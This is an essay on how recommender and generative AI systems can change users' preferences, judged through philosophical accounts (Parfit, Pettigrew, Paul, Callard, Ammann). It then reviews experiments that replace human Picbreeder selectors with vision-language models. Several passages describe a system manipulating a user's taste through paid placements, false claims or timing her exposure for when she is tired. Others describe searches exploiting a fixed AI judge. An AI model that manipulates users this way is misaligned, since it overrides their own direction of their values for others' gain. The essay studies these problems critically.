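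Unambiguous desirability can allow a discovery if the user would have liked it by her original taste. Suppose a car would have scored 6 on her original taste, but she had never thought of asking for one. Four cars then beat four faces by 24 to 20 on the original taste and by 32 to 4 on the later one. The constrained objective would still hold back the cars until the last step because they change her taste.

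Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a similar idea of satisfying the preferences a person would have if she were better informed, but they consider it only a partial solution. When someone's values really change, there may be no sense in which her new preferences are better informed than her old ones, so more information can't settle which to serve.

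Kanwal and Tran object in *Constructive Alignment* that unambiguous desirability would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is conservative, but they give an example in which it allows the system to act. Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but all the possible Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst. Unambiguous desirability therefore lets the system encourage either career.

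The faces-and-cars case also leaves out how the user feels about having her taste changed. She might like being won over by a picture but hate being won over by a false claim. Carroll and colleagues say that their model can express such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences. Suppose her original taste gave 25 points to being won over by a picture and none to being deceived. By that taste, four cars would now total 25 in the discovery and 0 in the paid placement, compared with 20 for faces. Unambiguous desirability would then allow the discovery and forbid the paid placement.

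So the two stories have the same structure only if we leave this information out. But to use it, a system would need to distinguish winning someone over from deceiving her, and a good deal of philosophy is about where that line falls.

### Weighing past and future selves

Derek Parfit doubted that anyone can judge a life from outside time because, as Carroll and colleagues summarise his argument, a person makes each evaluation at a particular moment. He used past desires to test the idea that all moments count equally. In his example, a man who once wanted above all to be a poet, but no longer cares about poetry, doesn't seem to have a reason to write poems now.

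This suggests that once the user loves cars, her earlier taste for faces gives the system little reason to go back to them. It doesn't settle whether to show her the first car, because she doesn't yet want cars and the system would have to create that desire. Under one theory that Parfit discussed, people should act on their present aims and give no special weight to aims they will have later. On this view the system should show faces now, but switch to cars if her taste changes.

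The obvious objection is that this theory gives a manipulated taste full authority as soon as it exists. A defender could reply that nobody else has the standing to overrule what a person wants now. A selection tool built on this theory would ask the user what she wants, act on her latest answer and ignore her older choices. It would respond quickly to Stanley's interest in cars, but it would also start showing Bob conspiracy theories as soon as he believed them.

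The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes making such decisions by taking a weighted average of how much a person's different selves value each option. In the example, if the two tastes have equal weight, four cars score (0 + 32) / 2 = 16 and four faces score (20 + 4) / 2 = 12, so cars win. Faces win if the original taste has more than about 58% of the weight.

This gives a vague conflict a definite answer, but someone still has to choose the weights. Carroll and colleagues point out that reassessing the weights at every decision can lead to inconsistent plans. For example, the user might agree to some cars on condition that half her pictures are still faces, then drop the condition once she loves cars. They also doubt that the weights are separate from the preferences, since Bob's dislike of conspiracy theories may already include his view of how much his future self should count if he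 comes to believe them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry, more fundamentally, that dividing someone into moments ignores what makes her one person. A defender of weighting her preferences at different moments could still give those produced by manipulation a weight near zero, but would first have to decide that she had been manipulated, and averaging doesn't help with that.

A tool could apply Pettigrew's idea by letting the user reserve a share of each screen for her earlier interests. It would have to keep that share fixed until she deliberately changed it. If it adjusted the share according to her clicks, items matching her new taste would soon fill the whole screen.

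### Asking her afterwards

Another way to decide which preferences should count is to ask the user later whether she's glad they changed. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for government "nudges", which steer people's choices without forcing them. They said a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) explains the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein's worry that if a nudge changes someone's values, she may approve of it afterwards only because of that change.

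That happens in both stories, because by her later taste the user prefers the cars by 32 to 4, whether she discovered them or believed a false claim. Carroll and colleagues attribute a stricter test to Pettigrew, which requires a person to approve both before and after her taste changes. Their concept of unambiguous desirability generalizes this test. But by her original taste, the user would reject the cars in both stories, so the stricter test can't distinguish the stories either.

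People's preferences can also adapt to what is available, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, citing the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. A user might say she's happy with cars because she has given up on getting the program to produce a good face.

A later review would be more useful if it covered more than the pictures. The tool could tell the user that a car maker had paid for the first car and that the claim about artists was false, then ask what she thought of how her taste had changed. She might well still love cars, because the change in this example is permanent. But she could object to how it happened, which she can't do by rating a car.

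### Choosing a change before you understand it

Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that change the person who makes them, such as having a child. People can't know beforehand what the experience will be like, and their values will have changed by the time they judge the result. Paul argues that they therefore can't make these choices in the usual way, by predicting how much they will like each outcome. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had made a related argument that a big decision changes the basis for judging whether it is rational.

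A new taste in pictures is much less serious than having a child, and people can usually try a picture before deciding whether they want more like it. In the example, though, seeing one car changes the user's taste, so she can't try one before the change happens.

Paul's answer is that people can instead choose in order to find out who they would become. This fits Picbreeder well, because someone can want surprises without wanting any particular one. A tool could therefore ask a user at the start of a session how far to stray from her current interests. If she asked for surprises, she would have agreed to the unexpected car but not to a lie about what artists think. However, she would not know which surprises she might later regret, and the setting would not protect her from a company that treated her agreement as permission for anything.

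In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard is more optimistic that people can change their values rationally. Someone may sense that classical music is valuable before she can fully appreciate it. She listens, gets bored, tries again, and gradually comes to value it. Callard argues that her early, incomplete grasp of that value can give her a reason to keep going. Her later values are partly her own achievement because she worked towards them.

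Stanley doesn't seem to fit this account, since he had no inkling that he wanted a car. A defender could say that the account applies from the moment he noticed the wheels. They appeared by luck, but he then chose car-like shapes for several generations and developed the interest himself. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the interest began. An advertiser can create an inkling too, and someone who pursues it with great effort may only be serving the advertiser's aims.

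A tool that followed Callard's account would introduce a new subject gradually, mix it in with the old one, and let the user decide whether to pursue it. If one of fifteen small images showed an odd shape with wheels, she would do far more of the work of developing the new interest herself than if the screen were full of finished cars. In the example, the change happens in a single step, so she has no chance to do that work. Callard's account is more helpful for ordinary sessions, where interests probably develop more slowly.

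### Judging the process

The researcher Nora Ammann focuses on how values change and sets aside whether the new values are good. Two people might both come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively, free to stop at any time. The other joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. They end up with the same taste, but most people would say that only the cult did something wrong. Ammann suggests that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more easily they can slow, stop or redirect it.

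Some changes in taste are neither forced nor deliberate. A person might gradually come to love jazz because a recommender system kept offering him videos about it, and the company that chose the videos had its own interests.

One objection is that a rule requiring an exit at every point would forbid worthwhile changes that can't be stopped halfway. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy means missing some changes people would have been glad of, but thinks giving it up would risk much worse. That seems a sensible trade for systems used by millions of people, where a mistake is hard to notice and even harder to undo.

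Ammann's account would require a selection tool to let people pause, change direction and return to earlier branches. Picbreeder already allowed much of this. But returning to earlier pictures doesn't always restore a person's earlier taste. The user in the example could reopen her old faces at any time, and each would still score only 1. To protect her, the tool would have to warn her before her taste changed, or slow the change down.

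We can also check the limits on influence that Kanwal and Tran propose against the two stories:

| Limit | Discovery | Paid placement |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't regret the result, by her taste at the end | Passes | Passes |
| Her preferences don't move too far in total or too fast in one step, compared with a baseline | Passes or fails, depending on the limit | Same result as the discovery |
| The system doesn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences | Passes | Fails |

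As with Bob and Diana, the limit on factual error separates the two cases. But that limit would miss manipulation that involves no false beliefs. For example, a system could learn when she was tired and show her cars only at those times. Ammann's test could catch this, since the system would be exploiting a state in which she was less able to direct the change. The two tests cover different kinds of manipulation, so a tool would need both.

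Kanwal and Tran also want systems to keep people's options open when it's unclear what those people want, and they want stricter requirements for systems with more influence. A simple drawing program with brief effects may need very little of this, while an assistant that remembers its users for years would need much more.

### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that AI systems should target preferences at all. They argue that a system should follow standards suited to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant are those of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain what the user wants. It helps the user make hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and it lets the user's values grow through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people's interests.

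They point out that developers already do something close to this. People who compare chatbots' answers for RLHF usually follow written instructions to judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally like it, so their choices are evidence about a standard for answers.

This approach can judge the two stories without adding up anyone's scores. A tool for exploring images ought to offer variety, so it may include a car. It shouldn't lie about artists or hide that someone paid for a picture, whatever the user comes to like afterwards. People routinely judge teachers, salespeople and friends this way without a theory of which self counts. Carroll and colleagues draw some hope from this, since people generally manage to help each other acceptably as they change.

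The main objection is that the standard uses the word "manipulating", which is what we were trying to define. People also disagree about what a good assistant would do, and the companies that build assistants have an interest in the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that society will have to settle the standards collectively, and expect different systems to follow different ones. That makes the problem more manageable, because it's easier to agree on what an image tool may do than on what influence is legitimate in general. But people's ideas of good assistance can change too, for example if they get used to flattery.

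They also suggest a way to weaken the incentive to influence people. A system that adds up rewards across different instructions may gain by persuading its user to give easier ones. Under their proposal, the system's preferences would be complete only within a fixed sequence of instructions. It would try to do well at whatever sequence it got, but would have no preference between sequences.

The same approach could work for tastes. The image generator would show the user good faces while she wanted faces and good cars once she wanted cars, and would treat the two histories as impossible to compare. It would therefore have no reason to change what she wanted. A car might still appear by chance and change her taste, as one did for Stanley, but the system wouldn't have shown it for that purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it's still unclear how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

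## What happens when a model replaces the human selector

A more drastic way to remove the incentive is to replace the human selectors with a trained model that chooses which images to keep and is never updated. The system then gains nothing by changing its users' tastes, because their choices no longer affect its score. But a selector whose taste never changes may be unable to do what Stanley did.

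But a selector with fixed taste can still change goals. Someone who likes novelty can switch from alien faces to a car-like shape just because faces no longer feel new, and a model with a matching novelty bonus would do the same. So a frozen model could in principle have found Stanley's car, provided it could recognise something good that it wasn't looking for.

### Earlier attempts

In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune describe an early attempt to automate the role of Picbreeder's users. An innovation engine uses a neural network that recognises 1,000 categories of object, and keeps the highest-scoring image in each. If a random change to the best "banana" produces a better "bubble" than the current one, the new image replaces it, so images in one category can lead to better images in another. Many of the results were recognisable,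 but Lehman and colleagues point out that the engine's criteria for what is interesting are fixed.

Language models made broader judgements possible. Hand-written measures of novelty tend to reward trivial variations, such as new arrangements of cutlery. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues, 2023) instead used a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, and made a game-playing agent practise the others far less. This worked better than choosing tasks by learning progress alone. But in the Minecraft-like test, the "boring" tasks were mostly repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, so the test showed that the model could spot triviality, which is only a small part of taste.

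*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a step that compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive. A fixed model can then reject a task late in a run even if it would have accepted the same task at the start.

### Two thousand sessions of Picbreeder

Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's users with vision-language models, which take in both images and text. They mostly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model saw 100 images from a shared archive and either branched from one or started from scratch. It then chose parents from 15 images in each of 20 generations and published one image with a title. Separate copies of the model rated published images from 1 to 5, and these ratings affected which images were shown in later sessions. Each setting had six runs of 2,000 sessions.

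The researchers first let the models decide when to publish, but the models quickly published near-identical images, so the researchers fixed the session length. They also told the models to evolve images that resembled familiar objects, an instruction Picbreeder's users did not have.

To measure variety, the researchers used a neural network that turns each image, x, into a point, with similar images close together. A program picked 100 representative images, c₁ to c₁₀₀, by repeatedly adding the one furthest from those it already had. Visual coverage is the smallest radius at which circles around these representatives take in the whole archive:

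R = max over x of (min over i of distance(x, cᵢ))

This score depends on only about 101 images, all at least R apart, so the other 1,900 could be copies of one picture without lowering the score. Semantic coverage is the same measure applied to one-sentence captions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Semantic recall measures how closely the archive's best matches resemble 1,824 kinds of object. Tree balance measures how evenly branching was spread across the archive.

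| Selector | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, default (remembers one past step) | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
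| Model, remembers ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Model, remembers whole session and has instructions to be novel | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

At the default setting, the model's archives were no more visually varied than those produced by random choices. The model produced more recognisable pictures and came close to people on semantic recall, but its archives often contained dozens of slight variations on the same fox or fishbone.

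The model's low tree balance shows that it kept branching from the same few images. This barely changed when the researchers replaced some of its selections with random ones. The random selections made the images more varied, but using many of them made the images less clear. Earle and colleagues call the repeated branching "stubborn favoritism" and think it could be a barrier to using such models for open-ended search.

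### Soda cans and static

The model repeated itself even when given a longer memory of ten past steps. It filled archives with near-photographic soda-can lids, and visual coverage fell well below that of random choices. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the team's web page about the project, shows the top-rated images from one of these runs. All of them are can lids with the maximum rating of 5.

Earle and colleagues suggest that the model falls into "auto-sycophantic loops", in which its earlier choices reinforce its later ones. This resembles the way people come to like what they have chosen, and a model could therefore behave as if its taste had shifted even after its training is over. The explanation is still a guess, because the models that remembered the whole session had more varied archives but were also told to be novel. The experiment can't separate the effect of memory from the effect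 of that instruction.

Giving the models different personalities worked better. Another language model wrote short personality descriptions, such as a preference for a particular yellow or the outlook of a bored teenager, and each session used one at random. With only ten personalities, the archive split into separate groups of similar images. For example, models given the personality of someone looking for the red of terracotta published many almost identical red squares.

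With 1,000 personalities, visual coverage rose from 0.614 to 0.665, about three quarters of the way to the human score. Earle and colleagues suspect that these selectors rarely saw images that matched their personalities, so they had to start from images they wouldn't have made. Stanley did something similar when he branched from someone else's image of an alien.

These archives also matched the human one on semantic coverage, but uninterpretable images may have inflated their scores. Between 10 and 20% of their images were dense patterns that people couldn't interpret. Gemini both chose the images and wrote their captions, so if it captioned one such pattern as a whirlpool and another as a siren, the two would add to the archive's semantic coverage. The researchers propose captioning each image several times to check whether the descriptions agree.

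### Two routes to a car

Both archives contain a car. The human lineage runs from a face through an eye and a frog to the car. The model's lineage starts with a "Chrome Bird", then goes through a driver's seat, a dashboard, a badge and a hood ornament to a series of chrome cars. Earle and colleagues conclude that people seem to take larger steps in meaning between one published image and the next than the model does.

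The model's sessions didn't share a memory, and the model never saw the titles of earlier images. The theme probably survived because the model interpreted the same shiny shapes in much the same way in every session. On Picbreeder, the next user might have interpreted them differently, for example as a frog.

This is only one pair of lineages, though, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. About 29% of human sessions lasted longer than 20 generations, and one lasted 765, so some of the human leaps may have been many generations of selection that the archive recorded as a single step.

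### What the experiment says about taste

People's taste might help discovery because it differs from person to person, or because each person's taste changes. The personality experiment found that variety across personalities helped, but each personality stayed the same throughout its session, so the experiment didn't test whether changes in a person's taste also help.

The comparison with people is also uncontrolled. The human archive grew between 2008 and about 2016, and its many users could see titles and browse further than the models could. There is only one such archive, so we don't know how much its scores would vary if people started again. The models' instructions may explain some of their persistence, because a can lid satisfies a request for familiar objects. Earle and colleagues say that careful studies with human judges would help calibrate their measures.

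The findings concern Gemini 2.5 Pro and a few other models. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro did worse and often kept choosing mushrooms, while two small Qwen models produced almost nothing but noise, so a better general model is not necessarily a better selector. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models, perhaps partly because a run as large as the human archive, with full memory, costs about $10,000.

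More encouragingly, when the researchers took a skull that a model had bred and varied its network's connections one at a time, most changes still gave a skull. The network was therefore more robust than the copy that Kumar and colleagues had trained, but it lacked the human-bred original's separate controls for features such as the mouth. A model's choices may preserve some of what makes an image a good starting point, though a single skull is weak evidence.

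### AI judges in other fields

Research on other AI judges suggests the problem isn't limited to Picbreeder. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate how interesting maths problems were. The models' average ratings tracked people's fairly well, and the best model's tracked them about as closely as one half of the people's ratings tracked the other half's. But most models didn't reproduce the spread of human ratings. Combining four models came much closer, which is consistent with the benefit of adding personalities. Unlike people, reasoning models also treated "interesting" as nearly the same as "difficult".

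Judging pictures can be harder for models. In *TASTE* (2026), vision-language models compared pairs of AI-generated graphic designs and agreed with the majority of five designers only 51 to 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One reason is that the models often changed their answer when the two designs swapped places. When their answer stayed the same, agreement rose to 55 to 66%.

The most informative results on using a model as the selector come from mathematics. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether a language model could identify the theorems that mathematicians single out in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs. Given one theorem that Mathlib's contributors had listed as a main result and one they hadn't, the model ranked the listed one higher 76% of the time.

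The model did worse at two tasks that matter more in a breeding session. One was picking the original theorem from a group of close variants, which it did correctly 45% of the time, compared with 26% for guessing. A selector faces a similar choice in every generation, because the images on the screen are usually siblings.

The model was also close to guessing at identifying a library's main definitions, with 55% accuracy. Counting how often later work used each definition was more accurate, at 68%. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. Definitions are a kind of stepping stone, so this independently supports Stanley's view that people can't easily recognise stepping stones in advance. It also suggests that AI judges have no special advantage in recognising them.

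### How quickly a frozen judge goes out of date

If nobody updates the model acting as judge, the search keeps favoring old taste, which is a form of lock-in. In some fields this may take years to matter. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used papers published up to 2024 to train models to predict which of two papers would get more citations. Their 30-billion-parameter judge was right about 83.1% of pairs from 2025 and 82.7% of those from the earlier period. But the accuracy of judges built on an older family of models held up less well, with the best one falling from 81.5% to 73.9%.

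Gangloff found that taste was stable over a longer period. A simple formula fitted to papers from 2010 to 2018 predicted which results authors would highlight in 2025 and 2026 about as well as a newly fitted formula did, although its accuracy was modest. Both studies measure a community's overall taste, which could stay steady while individuals change their minds in different directions.

A frozen judge would miss the rise in human standards seen on Chatbot Arena. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.26 million blind votes between chatbots whose versions never changed. Besides choosing a winner, voters could say that both answers were bad. For the same pair of chatbots, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, this share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same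 voters became harsher over time, so new voters can't explain the whole increase.

However, when voters did pick a winner in 2024, the stronger chatbot's share of the wins showed no trend. A judge frozen in 2023 would therefore still have ranked those chatbots correctly a year later, but it would have accepted answers that people had begun to reject. Freezing the judge is less of a problem for reward models that only need to rank outputs than for a search that stops, or publishes, once its judge accepts a result.

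Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters raised their standards or got better at noticing flaws. Votes about which answer is better may also be more stable than taste in pictures, where boredom can reverse people's preferences.

### Exploiting a judge that can't change its mind

A frozen model's preferences stay the same during a search, but the search can find images that the model scores highly by mistake. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images with the same kind of network as Picbreeder and selected those that an image classifier recognised most confidently. They had hoped for recognisable pictures. Many of the images meant nothing to people, yet the classifier was over 99% confident that each showed a particular object.

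The classifier had learned only the features that distinguish one category from another, and a good example needs more than those. An image with some orange on a watery blue background could pass as a starfish. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) states the general rule: "A search objective cannot recover a property that its evaluator systematically ignores."

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to make their classifiers harder to fool by adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate category. For the classifier of handwritten digits, 15 rounds of this made no difference, because evolution kept producing new images that fooled it. For the classifier of everyday objects, the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88% to 12%.

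But the repaired classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable images from Picbreeder into the new category. It had learned to detect the style of drawing, so as a selector it would have rejected many of the pictures that people had worked to breed. Averaging three different networks didn't solve the problem either, since evolution still fooled the average with at least 90% confidence in 231 of 1,000 categories.

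Those classifiers are old now, but *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* compares the static in its 1,000-personality archives to these fooling images. The risk grows when developers train a system against the judge, as Tong and colleagues did by using theirs to reward a model for proposing research ideas. A judge that is accurate on papers people wrote can still misjudge ideas from a system trained to score well with it.

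A person's changing taste offers some protection against a program that repeats the same trick. Someone who had seen 50 can lids would probably be sick of them and stop picking them, but the models kept giving them full marks.

Developers can update a judge with people's latest choices, which would help with both exploitation of the judge and its reliance on old taste. But if the system's own users supply those choices, this can bring back the incentive that freezing the judge removed. Collecting choices from people who have never used the system would weaken that incentive, but they may not want what its users want.
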